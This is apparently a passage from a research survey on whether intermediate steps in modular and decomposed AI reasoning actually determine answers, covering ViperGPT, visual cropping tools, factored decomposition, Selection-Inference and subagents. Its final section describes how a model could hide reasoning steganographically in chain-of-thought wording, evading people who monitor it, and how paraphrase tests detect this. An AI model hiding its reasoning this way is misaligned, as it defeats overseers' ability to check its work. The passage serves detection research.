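- `simple_query` sends a question in ordinary language to BLIP-2, a general vision-language model, and returns its answer.
- `llm_query` sends a text question to GPT-3, which doesn't see the image.

To answer "How many muffins can each kid have for it to be fair?", the program calls `find("muffin")` and `find("kid")`, gets eight muffins and two kids, and divides 8 by 2.

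Nobody trains these modules together on the final answers, so end-task supervision can't push `find` to do another module's work. The detector receives the image and, from the question, only the word "muffin", so it passes the swap test by construction. Surís and colleagues cite the unfaithful modules of earlier networks as a reason for their design, which they say "guarantees faithfulness by construction". This is true of the links between steps, because Python computes the answer from the values earlier calls returned, but it isn't guaranteed for what happens inside a call.

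### Splitting a question and forwarding it

With ViperGPT's functions, Codex could write at least three programs for "How many red cars are there?"

| Program | Text the vision models receive | What a reader can check |
|---|---|---|
| Call `find("car")`, keep the crops that pass `verify_property("car", "red")`, count them | "car", then "car" and "red" | Every car, the color decision for each, the count |
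| Call `find("red car")`, count the crops | "red car" | The selected crops, the count |
| Call `simple_query("How many red cars are there?")` | The whole question | The answer |

The last program forwards the whole question to BLIP-2, which answers it alone, so the program explains almost nothing about the answer. By the definition used here, this isn't leakage, because the program explicitly assigns the whole question to that call. The swap test can't detect it, since no part of the question is left outside the call to change. But forwarding is easy to see in the code, unlike a leak through a contextualized vector.

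Codex learns to do this from the examples in ViperGPT's prompt. One of them answers "What is in front of the horse?" with a single call containing that exact question, and a comment notes that the question contains a relation, "so ask directly". Another calls `find("black cup")`, which merges finding and filtering. In a third, the program has already picked out an animal that isn't eating, but it still sends BLIP-2 the crop with the question "What kind of animal is eating?", when "What kind of animal is this?" would have been enough.

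Some programs split the question into steps for one image and forward it whole for another. In the example "Is there a backpack to the right of the man?", the program looks for a man and compares positions, but if the detector finds no man, the program sends BLIP-2 the original question. A reader therefore needs a record of the calls that ran, as well as the code, to tell whether BLIP-2 received the whole question. The example for OK-VQA, a benchmark that requires outside knowledge, always does both. It gets one guess by asking what is happening in the image and passing the reply to GPT-3, and another by sending BLIP-2 the whole question. A last step receives both guesses and the question. This resembles the 2015 module network, in which an LSTM produced its own answer alongside the modules.

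Other systems of the time had a similar component. *Visual Programming* (2022) lists only two modules for judging statements about pairs of images, a general question-answering model and an expression evaluator.

### What the 2023 ablations found

Surís and colleagues reported that ViperGPT scored 48.1% on GQA, compared with 44.7% for BLIP-2 alone, and 51.9% on OK-VQA, compared with 45.9%. Since BLIP-2 is one of ViperGPT's modules, these scores don't show how much the program contributes. In *Modular Visual Question Answering via Code Generation*, Subramanian, Narasimhan and colleagues (2023) found that generated programs improved GQA accuracy by a similarly modest 2% or so over a baseline without code.

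Khandelwal, Pavlick and Sun (2023), in *Analyzing Modular Approaches for Visual Question Decomposition*, investigated this on five benchmarks. VQAv2 mostly tests basic perception, and GQA tests compositional questions. OK-VQA and A-OKVQA also test outside knowledge and common sense, and ScienceQA contains school science questions. They used a language model to grade the free-form answers, because word matching would reject "riding a horse" when the reference answer is "horseback riding".

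The original ViperGPT used a different selection of functions for each benchmark. Khandelwal and colleagues gave Codex the full set of image functions for every benchmark, which they call the task-agnostic setting. They also removed BLIP-2 in one ablation and all modules except BLIP-2 in another. Codex wrote new programs for each version.

| System | VQAv2 | GQA | OK-VQA | A-OKVQA | A-OKVQA, multiple choice | ScienceQA, multiple choice |
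|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 alone | 64.8 | 51.1 | 59.5 | 63.5 | 26.2 | 37.0 |
| ViperGPT, task-agnostic | 63.9 | 52.6 | 57.1 | 61.7 | 52.9 | 36.0 |
| ViperGPT without BLIP-2 | 55.0 | 46.9 | 49.6 | 44.9 | 43.1 | 33.2 |
| ViperGPT with only BLIP-2, general examples | 61.0 | 45.5 | 53.0 | 57.8 | 58.9 | 47.7 |
| ViperGPT with only BLIP-2, examples from each benchmark | 64.4 | 47.8 | 53.8 | 47.2 | 56.6 | 46.6 |

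BLIP-2 alone beats the task-agnostic system in four of the six columns, though by at most 2.4 points. Its one large loss, on multiple-choice A-OKVQA, is probably because BLIP-2 picked the option it gave the highest likelihood, whereas ViperGPT wrote an answer and a language model matched it to the nearest option. When BLIP-2 writes answers to A-OKVQA questions, it scores 63.5.

Khandelwal and colleagues conclude that ViperGPT's lead over BLIP-2 came from choosing modules for each task. On the benchmarks' usual metrics, the average lead across GQA and OK-VQA falls from 8.7 points to −0.8 in the task-agnostic setting. The 8.7 probably overstates the original lead, because it compares ViperGPT's published scores with a new run of BLIP-2 that did worse than the published one. With published scores for both, the average lead is 4.7 points. Khandelwal and colleagues also couldn't rerun the original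 setup because its task-specific prompts were unavailable, and some of the drop may come from losing the examples in those prompts. For OK-VQA, the original setup used no object detector, and its only perception function was `simple_query`.

Without BLIP-2, ViperGPT kept on average 84% of its score on free-form answers and 87% on multiple choice. With only BLIP-2, and using the better set of examples for each benchmark, the figures were 95% and 122%. The 84% depends heavily on the scoring method. Under the usual word-matching metrics, the same calculation gives about 44%, and the OK-VQA score falls from 37.2 to 7.7. Khandelwal and colleagues have good reason to distrust those metrics, since the language-model judge was right in 93% of the disagreements they examined. But those disagreements came from ordinary ViperGPT, BLIP-2 and a prompting method, not from the version without BLIP-2.

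If BLIP-2 alone does as well as the whole system, a high score is no evidence that the program's steps were necessary. If removing BLIP-2 also leaves most of the system's score intact, the other modules can replace much of its work. The system can apparently answer many questions correctly in more than one way, so a researcher can't tell from the score which way it used.

Neither ablation measures faithfulness. Codex rewrites the programs after each change, so the comparison shows whether the system can still answer questions without a module, not what the module contributed to a particular answer. If a program forwards everything to BLIP-2, its trace can be accurate but explain very little. A program with many steps can also reach the right count from the wrong boxes, and detecting this requires checking module outputs, as was done with the 2020 annotations for NLVR2. Khandelwal and colleagues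 observe that the version with only BLIP-2 often makes a single direct call, and that the full system tends to fall back on its question-answering module for ScienceQA, but they don't report how often programs forward the question. About a fifth of the ScienceQA programs also failed to run, which lowers ViperGPT's score for reasons unrelated to its modules.

They also tried splitting questions without code. A language model that can't see the image asks BLIP-2 one follow-up question at a time and then answers the original question. This method got 92% of the free-form score of the ViperGPT version that uses only BLIP-2, and scored higher on both multiple-choice tests (63.0 against 58.9, and 64.6 against 47.7). The image can influence the final answer only through BLIP-2's replies, but a follow-up can still contain most of the original question. For "Has the food this woman is preparing been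 fried?", the second follow-up was "Has the lettuce been fried?"

### When the answering model can call visual tools

Codex and BLIP-2 are now long outdated. By 2025, researchers were training a single vision-language model to call visual tools while reasoning, most often to crop and enlarge part of the image. The trace looks like a program in which the model requests a region, receives a crop and then draws a conclusion. But the model still has the full image and the whole question when it draws that conclusion, so the crop is not a bottleneck. Researchers test whether the crop matters by changing it and checking whether the answer changes.

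*On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* tested DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner, two models trained to crop images. It replaced each crop with one that barely overlapped the original crop and left the written reasoning unchanged. On V\*, a benchmark about small objects in large images, accuracy fell by 1.1 and 1.6 points respectively, and neither change was statistically significant. Inserting errors into the written reasoning lowered accuracy by 13.1 and 8.2 points.

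This test has a leak of its own. The model wrote some of the text after seeing the real crop, so a sentence such as "the glove is blue rubber" can preserve the information after the crop is gone. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, avoided this by replacing every crop with a random one while the model was still reasoning. They tested six open models. The V\* results, in percent, were:

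| Model | Tool calls per question | No tools | Real crops | Random crops | Random crops, forced to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 1.0 | 83.3 | 83.3 | 83.8 | – |
| Pixel Reasoner | 0.9 | 81.2 | 84.8 | 82.7 | – |
| Thyme | 0.1 | 80.2 | 83.2 | 82.2 | – |
| Mini-o3 | 2.1 | 82.3 | 87.8 | 23.6 | 36.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 1.1 | 84.2 | 91.1 | 30.4 | 73.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 1.1 | 82.0 | 86.4 | 38.2 | 69.6 |

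DeepEyes requests a crop for about four in five questions and does as well with random crops as with the ones it chooses. Thyme rarely calls a tool on this benchmark, so its result is much less informative.

The last three models do react to bad crops, often noticing that the crop is wrong and requesting others until they reach the limit of 12 calls without answering. Forcing an answer at that point recovers much of the loss for the Qwen models, but they still score well below their results without tools. Random crops therefore seem to mislead or disrupt the model as well as withhold evidence, so the drop overstates how much the real crops helped. For Qwen3-VL-8B, using tools had added only 6.9 points.

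A finer test by Wang and colleagues comes close to the swap test. They keep everything up to and including a tool call fixed, supply either the real crop or a random one, and measure the model's preference for the correct answer each time:

VEG = g(real crop) − g(random crop).

Here g is the probability of the correct option minus that of the most probable wrong option, and visual evidence gain (VEG) is g with the real crop minus g with a random one. The absolute value of VEG was below 0.01 for 81% of DeepEyes's calls, 56% of Qwen3-VL-8B's and 29% of Mini-o3's. After a DeepEyes call, g rose by 0.41 on average with the real crop and by 0.36 with a random one, so most of the rise didn't depend on what the crop showed.

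Calls matter more when the model is unsure. In 64% of Qwen3-VL-8B's calls, g was already above 0.95 before the call, and VEG averaged about zero. In the rest, VEG averaged 0.55. Wang and colleagues also find that most of the accuracy gained from tools comes from a minority of well-used calls. That follows partly from their definition, since they count a run as well used only if some crop raised the probability of the correct answer.

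Guo, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *With Tools or Because of Tools?*, removed tool results altogether from Thyme and DeepEyesV2, a newer DeepEyes model. Both models write code to edit images or compute values. On questions about real-world scenes, DeepEyesV2's correctness matched its normal run on 90.0% of questions when an empty placeholder replaced the result. Agreement was 82.8% when the call was removed but the result was kept, about the same as with no tools (82.9%). The text of the call seems to have affected the answer more than what the tool returned. For Thyme, agreement was almost the same whether the result or the call was removed (99.2% and 99.4%).

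Of the problems that DeepEyesV2 and Thyme solved with tools, 93.2% and 96.0% respectively were also solvable without them. A problem counted as solvable without tools if either the same model with tools disabled or a separately trained text-only reasoner got it right, so there were two chances to solve each problem without tools. In *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared performance with and without the cropping tool at each stage of training. Most of the improvement also appeared without the tool, and training mainly reduced the errors that tool calls caused.

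Tool outputs can still change answers, sometimes for the worse. *ToolGate* (2026) found that most tool calls by Qwen3-VL-30B left its immediate answer unchanged, but in 43 of the 309 cases where the model was right and the tool output was wrong, the answer became wrong. In *Learning to Seek Evidence* (2025), hiding the image region an agent had chosen to rely on worsened its Brier score, a measure of error in predicted probabilities, by 0.029 over 77 cases.

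These intervention results come mostly from small open models. Wang and colleagues point out that outsiders can't replace the intermediate crops in closed models such as OpenAI's o3. *Silent Failures in Multimodal Agentic Search* (2026) tested Gemini 3.1, but by blanking the input image rather than a tool's output. Only 2 of Gemini's 75 correct answers stayed correct, and none did for three other models. Nearly all the correct answers therefore depended on the image, but this test doesn't show whether they also depended on the tools.

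### Rewarding useful crops

Wang and colleagues suspect that the cause is reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer, though they haven't tested this by changing only the reward. With such a reward, a useful crop and an irrelevant one score the same if the answer is right, just as the intended and leaking versions of find[car] have the same loss. *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection* (2026) attributes the problem to training questions that a model can answer without zooming in, and selects the training data accordingly. *FaithEyes* (2026) trains a model to judge whether each of its own tool results helps answer the question.

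*On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* compared rewards by training the same starting model with each one. Rewarding tool use made the crops less informative. The paper's proposed reward requires a separate model to answer correctly from the crops alone, and favors small crops so that the model can't return the whole image. After training with this reward, replacing the model's crops with random ones lowered V\* accuracy by 3.7 points, a statistically significant but still small drop. The crops had become more informative, but the model could still answer from the full image.

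A real bottleneck would hide the full image from the model that answers. The same paper gives a rough estimate of how much accuracy that would lose, because it tested GPT-4o on the retrained model's crops alone. GPT-4o got 75.9% right on V\* but only 44.7% on HR-Bench 8K, which uses much larger images. With the full image available, Pixel Reasoner, which the retrained model builds on, scored 84.8% and 68.2% on these benchmarks in tests by Wang and colleagues.

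## Context passed between decomposed language-model calls

A visual system could make its answer depend on its crops by hiding the full image from the model that answers. Similarly, a text system can split a question into subquestions and send each to a subcall whose prompt omits the original question. In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) tested whether this method, called factored decomposition, produces more faithful traces than an ordinary chain of thought (CoT).

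### What each call receives

One of their worked examples asks what surname the wife of the NBA's all-time leading scorer had before she married, and offers four names. The method takes four steps:

1. Decompose. A call reads the question and the choices and writes a list of subquestions. The first asks which player holds the record. The second asks who is the wife of that player, with a blank where his name should go, and the third asks for her maiden name, with another blank.
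2. Answer. A new call receives a subquestion that has no blanks and returns a subanswer, here LeBron James.
3. Update. The decomposition call receives the subanswer and rewrites the list, so the next subquestion becomes "Who is the wife of LeBron James?" It can also drop or reword subquestions. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the model outputs a stop marker.
4. Recombine. A final call reads everything and picks one of the four names, Brinson.

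Every prompt also contains instructions and worked examples. Apart from those, the calls receive the following:

| Call | Original question and choices | Subquestions and subanswers |
|---|---|---|
| Decomposition | Yes | All so far |
| Subcall | No | One subquestion, with earlier subanswers filled in |
| Final call | Yes | All |

Only the subcalls are isolated, and they pass the swap test by construction. The other two calls receive the whole question, and one of them generates the subquestions.

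### Separating format from isolation

Radhakrishnan and colleagues used a model with the same base as Claude 1.3, which is now long outdated. They drew 300 questions from each of four multiple-choice tasks. HotpotQA and StrategyQA questions each require several facts, OpenBookQA covers elementary science, and TruthfulQA targets common misconceptions.

They also tested an intermediate method, CoT decomposition, in which the model writes subquestions and answers them in one continuous text with the original question in view. This method serves as a control because moving from CoT to CoT decomposition changes the format of the trace, and moving from CoT decomposition to factored decomposition adds isolation.

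Three tests measured faithfulness. The truncation test cuts the trace after each step and checks whether the model already gives the answer it would give after the full trace. If m(t) is the percentage of answers that match when the model gets a share t of the trace, the score is the area above the curve:

S = ∫₀¹ (100 − m(t)) dt.

Suppose 80% of answers match with no trace, 90% with half of it and 100% with all of it. The score is then 10, close to the result for CoT. A higher score means the answer depends on more of the trace.

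In the corruption test, the model adds a mistake to one step and continues from there. The score is the percentage of final answers that change. In one example, the model first concluded that spiders can help eggplant farmers control parasites. When it changed the subanswer about spiders' diet to "No, spiders do not eat pests or parasites", its final answer changed from yes to no.

The biased-context test adds a misleading cue that the trace is unlikely to mention, and measures the change in accuracy. One cue was a set of worked examples whose correct answer was always A, and the other was a user's suggestion of a wrong answer. The table averages the results for the two cues.

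| Measure (higher is better) | CoT | CoT decomposition | Factored decomposition | Change with format | Change with isolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 86.0 | 85.6 | 81.8 | −0.4 | −3.8 |
| Truncation sensitivity | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 | +0.9 | +8.8 |
| Corruption sensitivity (%) | 9.6 | 28.7 | 33.6 | +19.1 | +4.9 |
| Accuracy change under biased context (points) | −11.3 | −16.0 | −3.6 | −4.7 | +12.4 |

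The truncation and corruption tests both measure whether the answer depends on the trace, but the gains on the two tests come mostly from different changes. Format accounts for 19.1 of the 24 points gained in corruption sensitivity, while isolation accounts for 8.8 of the 9.7 points gained in truncation sensitivity. Someone who compared only CoT with factored decomposition would attribute both gains entirely to isolation.

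Even the last column may overstate the effect of isolation. The final prompt for factored decomposition describes the subanswers as carefully selected for accuracy and adds that "you should defer to them on all matters", while the final prompt for CoT decomposition only asks for the most likely answer. A model told to defer will probably follow a wrong subanswer more often, and a user's wrong suggestion less often, whether or not the subanswers came from separate calls. Adding the same instruction to CoT decomposition would separate its effect from that of isolation, but the paper reports no such run.

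The corruption prompt for CoT decomposition, as printed in the appendix, also has a small flaw. One of its three demonstrations of how to add a mistake leaves the correct answer unchanged. If the model sometimes copied that demonstration, the 28.7% figure is too low and the gap to factored decomposition is smaller than it appears.

The biased-context result gives the best evidence for isolation. Nearly all of that evidence comes from the suggested answer, which lowered accuracy by 21.3 points with CoT and 29.1 with CoT decomposition. Factored decomposition kept the suggestion out of the subcalls and lost the least, 9.2 points. Writing out subquestions in a single context seems to have made the model more susceptible to the suggestion, since it lost only 16.6 points when it answered from worked examples without any reasoning. The always-A cue had little effect (−1.2, −2.8 and +2.1 points,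 in the same order), and Radhakrishnan and colleagues attribute the gain to noise. They also warn that two of the four tasks have only two choices, which probably skews the results on those tasks.

Isolation lowered accuracy by 3.8 points, about two and a half standard errors if one treats the two sets of answers as independent. Prompting with worked examples but no reasoning gave 79.7% accuracy. Factored decomposition therefore kept only 2.1 of the 6.3 points that CoT gained, and its final call could have answered most questions correctly without any subanswers. As with the 2015 module network and its question-reading LSTM, accuracy is weak evidence of whether the intermediate steps contributed to the answers.

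All three tests change the trace or the question and then check only the final answer, not the subanswers. A direct test for leakage in CoT decomposition would keep a subquestion fixed, such as "When was the band The Shins formed?", add or remove the user's suggestion, and compare the subanswers.

### Selection-Inference

Creswell, Shanahan and Higgins (2022), in *Selection-Inference*, had drawn the boundary elsewhere. Their problems come with a list of statements, some of them irrelevant, and a question about them. Each reasoning step uses two calls:

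sₜ = Select(Cₜ, q)
fₜ = Infer(sₜ)
Cₜ₊₁ = Cₜ ∪ {fₜ}

Here Cₜ is the list of statements at step t, q is the question, sₜ is the selection, and fₜ is the inference, a new statement added to the list. After a fixed number of steps, the last inference is the answer. For the question "what is emily afraid of?", the selection is that Emily is a wolf and that wolves are afraid of mice, and the inference is that Emily is afraid of mice.

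The selection call reads the question and the whole list of statements. When the model wrote selections freely, it often made up facts, so Creswell and colleagues had it score the statements in the list and took the most likely one. The inference call receives the selection and some worked examples, but neither the question nor the earlier steps. In this version, no later call reads the question and overrides the inference.

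With a 7-billion-parameter model, Selection-Inference scored 58.75% on ten logic tasks, compared with 41.32% for chain-of-thought prompting. Isolation therefore need not lower accuracy, though the gain could come from splitting up the steps or preventing invented facts, which the method also does. Creswell and colleagues argued from the design that the trace determines the answer. They compared traces with correct proofs but did not change the traces to see whether the answers changed.

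Creswell and Shanahan (2022), in *Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models*, fine-tuned a newer version and added a halter, a model that decides when to stop. The halter's input depends on the dataset. On EntailmentBank, a set of school science questions, the halter first reads the question and the latest inference and decides whether they are enough to answer. It then receives a second prompt with only the inference and the answer choices, and picks the choice closest to the inference. On ProofWriter, which asks whether a statement is true or false, a single prompt contains the inference and the question, because "true" means nothing without the statement. The paper's diagram shows no direct link from question to answer, which fits the EntailmentBank version but not the ProofWriter one.

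Creswell and Shanahan tested whether answers depend on the trace by making a correct trace impossible. They supplied statements from a different problem on EntailmentBank, and the rules without the facts on ProofWriter. One baseline wrote a proof and an answer in a single call. The other was EntailmentWriter, an earlier proof-writing model that they extended to answer questions. The table gives accuracy in percent.

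| Statements supplied | Selection-Inference with halter | Proof and answer in one call | EntailmentWriter with answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| EntailmentBank, correct | 72.4 | 64.6 | 50.0 |
| EntailmentBank, from another problem | 9.4 | 30.0 | 23.0 |
| ProofWriter, complete | 78.3 | 65.4 | 53.5 |
| ProofWriter, rules only | 29.5 | 61.2 | 53.4 |

The baselines kept almost half their accuracy on EntailmentBank when given irrelevant statements and nearly all of it on ProofWriter without the facts, so they can't have relied much on valid proofs. Selection-Inference lost far more accuracy, but partly because it can return "Unknown", which counts as wrong here.

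Creswell and Shanahan report that Selection-Inference declined to answer 69.7% of the rules-only ProofWriter problems. If that share and the accuracy refer to the same problems, it answered the other 30.3% and got almost all of them right (29.5% of the total). This is surprising because guessing would have got only about half of them right. They point out that the rules can give an answer away, and suspect that the single-call baseline looks for a rule whose conclusion resembles the question. The selection call also reads the question, so it could choose the matching rule. The inference call could then state the rule's conclusion, and the halter could compare that with the question. Nobody has tested this explanation, but if it is right, the question influenced the answer through the selection.

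The paper also lacks a useful control, because it never tests a proof written in one call with the same halter on wrong or incomplete statements, although it uses that combination elsewhere. Some of the benefit that seems to come from the isolated inference call may therefore come from the halter's restricted prompt.

In the comparisons the paper does make with this combination, isolation lowers accuracy little or not at all. With a search over candidate steps, Selection-Inference scored 83.2% on EntailmentBank, compared with 82.9% for proofs written in one call. When the list included distracting statements, Selection-Inference scored 72.9% and the single-call proofs scored 76.2%. Selection-Inference made up facts in at most 1% of problems, while the single-call proofs contained made-up facts in 18% of problems without distractors and 40% with them.

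Unlike module networks, Creswell and Shanahan's system was never optimized as a whole for final answers. They trained each component separately on correct reasoning steps, so training did not reward the selection model for passing hints to the inference model. In a module network, training on final answers can lead a find module to do the work of filter.

### What still gets through

In both designs, a call that has read the question prepares the input of a call that hasn't. Four routes for information remain.

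The wording of a subquestion can leak the original question. In the worked example for factored decomposition that asks "Was Michael Jackson born in the United States?", the only subquestion repeats the question word for word. The subcall then answers the whole question, as BLIP-2 did when ViperGPT forwarded a whole question to it. The CoT decomposition version of the same example asks "Where was Michael Jackson born?" instead. Subquestions can also reveal the answer choices. For a question about how to describe a shoe changing form at a certain heat level, the subquestions go through the choices one by one, including whether "that could be described as the melting range of that item". As with ViperGPT's forwarded questions, the swap test can't detect this leakage, but a reader can by comparing the subquestion with the original.

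The choice of statements can settle the answer even when their wording is neutral. Suppose the list contains a white lion and a green lion, and the question is what color Greg the lion is. If the selection call passes on only the white lion, the inference call will conclude that lions are white, and nothing in its input shows that a green one existed. A choice of 2 statements from 16 has 120 possible outcomes, so it can carry up to about 6.9 bits, and a yes-or-no answer needs only one. The trace shows only the statements the model selected, so a reader has to check the full list to find what it left out. The choice of subquestions works in the same way, since a model that favors one answer can ask only about the evidence for it.

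Subanswers can contain more than the subquestion asked for. A worked example for the subcalls gives the height of the Eiffel Tower as "984 feet, or 1083 feet to the tip". If the original question is whether the tower is over 1,000 feet tall, the final call can support either answer by choosing between the two heights. An isolated subcall can't tailor the extra information to the original question, because its input doesn't include that question, but the final call can still use the information selectively.

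The largest leak is at the final call. In one factored trace, the question is when to watch out for vampires. The subanswers include that vampires do not exist, that they are active at night and that one should watch out "During a new moon". The final call chose "in dark places", which no subanswer mentions. Radhakrishnan and colleagues judged that over two-thirds of their corrupted traces contained errors that should almost certainly change the answer. If that proportion holds for factored traces, where only 33.6% of answers changed, the final answer stayed the same in about half of the cases where it should have changed, despite the instruction to defer.

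Withholding the question from the final call, as the EntailmentBank halter does, closes this leakage route only when the last inference states the answer in words. For "Was the band The Shins formed before the band Paramore?", the subanswers are 1996 and 2004 and the choices are yes and no. Without the question, the final call has no basis for deciding which order of the dates means yes. An extra subquestion, "Was 1996 before 2004?", would fix that but would require one more call.

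### When a subquestion lacks context

Isolation also causes problems when a subquestion omits information the subcall needs. Radhakrishnan and colleagues told the subcalls to reply "Unknown" to such subquestions, giving "What is the dog's name?" as an example. They found that the decomposition call sometimes wrote such subquestions, and sometimes repeated them after getting no answer instead of adding the missing details.

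Their instructions try to prevent this by saying that each subquestion must stand on its own, must not refer to "the teacher" without explaining who that is, and should quote relevant passages in full. But every quoted passage brings back some of the original question, so supplying the missing context lets more information through the first of the four routes. The same conflict arose with the masked modules over phrases such as "the other one".

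Missing context can also look like an improvement in faithfulness. In another test, users described their own beliefs before asking about philosophy, politics or language technology. A model that ignored those beliefs would disagree with the user about half the time. The model disagreed 4.7% of the time with CoT, 5.2% with CoT decomposition and 14.7% with factored decomposition. Radhakrishnan and colleagues did not count the higher rate as a success. The model reasoned openly about what the user believed, and the subquestions probably gave the subcalls too little information to infer the user's views.

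Writing good subquestions takes skill, and weaker models do it less reliably. *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (2026) therefore kept manually verified decompositions for its main experiments.

### Recursive calls and subagents in 2026

A brief search found no replication of the 2023 experiment on a model from 2025 or 2026. Researchers have continued to test ordinary chains of thought, but these tests don't compare isolated calls with a shared context. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) scored individual steps from 16 frontier models and found that most of the reasoning was decorative, with large differences between tasks. On mathematics, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 54% for how often its steps were necessary.

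The most controlled comparison uses much smaller models. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, trained six-layer Transformers to evaluate expressions such as add(square(double(2)), 1), keeping only the last digit of each result. Doubling 2 gives 4, squaring that gives 16, which is kept as 6, and adding 1 gives 7. Two models learned from the same calculations. One read the full trace so far, while the other opened a new context for each function call, read only that call, and returned only its value. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) defines this second scheme formally.

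The table shows accuracy by length of trace, relative to the limit of 595 tokens on training traces.

| Length relative to the limit | Isolated calls (%) | Full trace (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5–1 | 99.6 | 99.6 |
| 1–1.25 | 99.3 | 79.0 |
| 1.5–2 | 99.6 | 14.2 |
| 3–5 | 92.4 | 10.1 |
| Over 5 | 76.4 | 9.7 |

Within the training range there is no gap, which fits the earlier finding that ordinary test scores don't expose leaks. Beyond it, the full-trace model soon falls to about the level of guessing a digit. Yang and colleagues explain this with a condition that amounts to the swap test. Let Π(x) be the part of trace x that belongs to the current subproblem, and let p be the model's prediction. The model is invariant if

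Π(x) = Π(x′) implies p(x) = p(x′).

A rule is invariant if its prediction changes only when the subproblem does. Isolated calls guarantee this because each one receives only its subproblem. For the full-trace model, Yang and colleagues consider an idealized learner that picks the shortest rule that fits its training data. If this rule is shorter than every rule that fits the data using the subproblem alone, it can't be invariant. An invariant rule would give the same correct answers from the subproblem alone, so it would be one of the rules it is supposed to be shorter than. The model must therefore get some familiar subproblem wrong when the surrounding text changes. For example, it may have learned to copy a value that happened to equal the answer in every training trace.

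The length results don't prove that this happened. Long traces exceed the lengths the full-trace model saw in training, whereas most isolated contexts don't. The isolated model also gets worse in the last row, where some of its contexts exceed those lengths. Changing the surrounding text while keeping its length fixed would better separate leakage from the effect of length.

In deployed systems, the limits are less strict. *Recursive Language Models* (2025) stores a long input in a Python environment, where a root model writes code that calls other language models. Each call receives whatever text the code passes, up to about 500,000 characters. The root model's instructions encourage it to batch related queries to reduce the number of calls, but batching puts several subproblems back into one context. *SemaClaw* (2026) uses an orchestrator agent to assign tasks to subagents and describes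 the interface between them as "fundamentally a prompt", so the orchestrator decides how much to include with each task.

Information can also pass between calls through files. In *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026), subagents have no access to the orchestrator's conversation, but the orchestrator can attach style guides, lists of statements already known to be false, and notes from earlier subagents. Files that the orchestrator assigns are part of the declared input, but a file that one subagent leaves in a shared workspace and another happens to read is not. A swap test would therefore have to vary the files as well as the conversation.

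Evaluations of subagents have focused more on lost context than on leaks. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) studied a system whose orchestrator hands coding tasks to a subagent through two free-text fields. The orchestrator was instructed to include relevant context but didn't have to copy the specification exactly. The researchers checked whether the finished code used the required input and output names, which are easy to search for. Information lost in the handoff affected 29 of 292 builds (9.9%). An agent that reads the specification file and writes the code itself has no such handoff.

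In *AOrchestra* (Ruan, Xu and colleagues, 2026), an orchestrator chooses each subagent's instruction, context, tools and model. On 50 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of general assistant tasks, subagents did best with context that the orchestrator had selected. Those that got only an instruction lacked information they needed, and those that got the full context had to deal with irrelevant material. Similarly, module networks that read a whole expression improved only after a learned memory picked out the useful words. The *AOrchestra* comparison measures task success, though, and a subagent can succeed by using information that a reader of the trace would not expect it to have.

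Comparing whole systems is even less informative about the effect of isolating contexts. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) examined 35 model-benchmark pairs. Orchestration raised accuracy by an average of 14.0 points where a single agent scored 45% or less, and lowered it by an average of 4.7 points where the single agent scored higher. Some of the gain came from tasks that the single agent had answered without using tools. Making a single GPT-5.5 agent act before answering, or use as many calls as the orchestrated one, closed only 7% to 37% of the gap. Separate contexts are one of several differences that could explain the rest.

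## Encoded and steganographic content in chains of thought

When a system sends a subquestion to a separate call, a tester can read the prompt and see how much of the original question it contains. A chain of thought is harder to check because the words that express the visible reasoning could also encode extra information, just as a contextualized vector for "cars" can encode "red".

*Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning* (Roger and Greenblatt, 2023) explains how a chain of thought can carry hidden information. Many sentences have several wordings that a human reader would find equally good. If there are eight, the choice among them can carry log₂ 8 = 3 bits that are not part of the meaning, and a model that continues the text could in principle read those bits. Roger and Greenblatt also describe how training could encourage this. Training favors correct answers, but it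 may discourage some of the steps that lead to them, because they make the text too long or because people don't like them. A model could satisfy both pressures by hiding those steps in its wording. Roger and Greenblatt add that this might be very hard to learn, since human writing contains almost no examples of it.

### Four behaviors

Suppose a model has to work out whether a lamp is on after ten instructions, each of which either flips the switch or leaves it alone. Its text could misrepresent or hide the reasoning in several ways:

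- In an unfaithful chain of thought, the text is readable but doesn't reflect how the model got the answer. The model might guess "on" and then write a plausible list of flips.
- In encoded reasoning, the model records the lamp's state after each instruction in text that no reader can understand, and uses that record to continue. The text doesn't try to look innocuous.
- In steganographic messaging, the model receives the ten states and hides them in innocuous text, such as a recipe. It has nothing to work out.
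- In steganographic reasoning, the model writes the recipe while working out the states, and reads each hidden state back to get the next one.

Papers use these terms differently. Roger and Greenblatt, for example, use "encoded reasoning" for the last of these behaviors.

Steganographic messaging is a risk when another reader knows how to recover the message. Steganographic reasoning matters even without a second reader, because it would let a model do long calculations that people checking its chain of thought could not see. A chain of thought can be unfaithful without containing hidden content, so unfaithfulness is not evidence of steganography.

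### Rewriting the text and keeping its meaning

A paraphrase test applies the swap test to wording. A second model rewrites the chain of thought in different words, the first model answers from the rewritten version, and the tester checks whether accuracy falls. If A is the answer, W the wording, M the meaning of the text and Q the question, then leakage through the wording means

I(A; W | M, Q) > 0.

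As in the swap test for modules, the tester has to supply the variation, here by rewriting the text.

Accuracy may also fall when there is no hidden content, because the rewrite may have dropped a number or a condition. One control would be to give both the original and the rewrite to an unrelated model. If that model loses just as much accuracy on the rewrite, the rewrite probably removed visible content.

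A score that stays stable after rewriting doesn't prove that the trace is free of hidden content either. Once hidden reasoning has produced the visible sentence "so the lamp is on", a faithful rewrite keeps that sentence's meaning and the answer stays the same. Rewriting the text at several points while the model is still generating it is a stricter test, because the model must continue from wording it didn't produce. But neither test will expose an unfaithful chain of thought that the model ignores.

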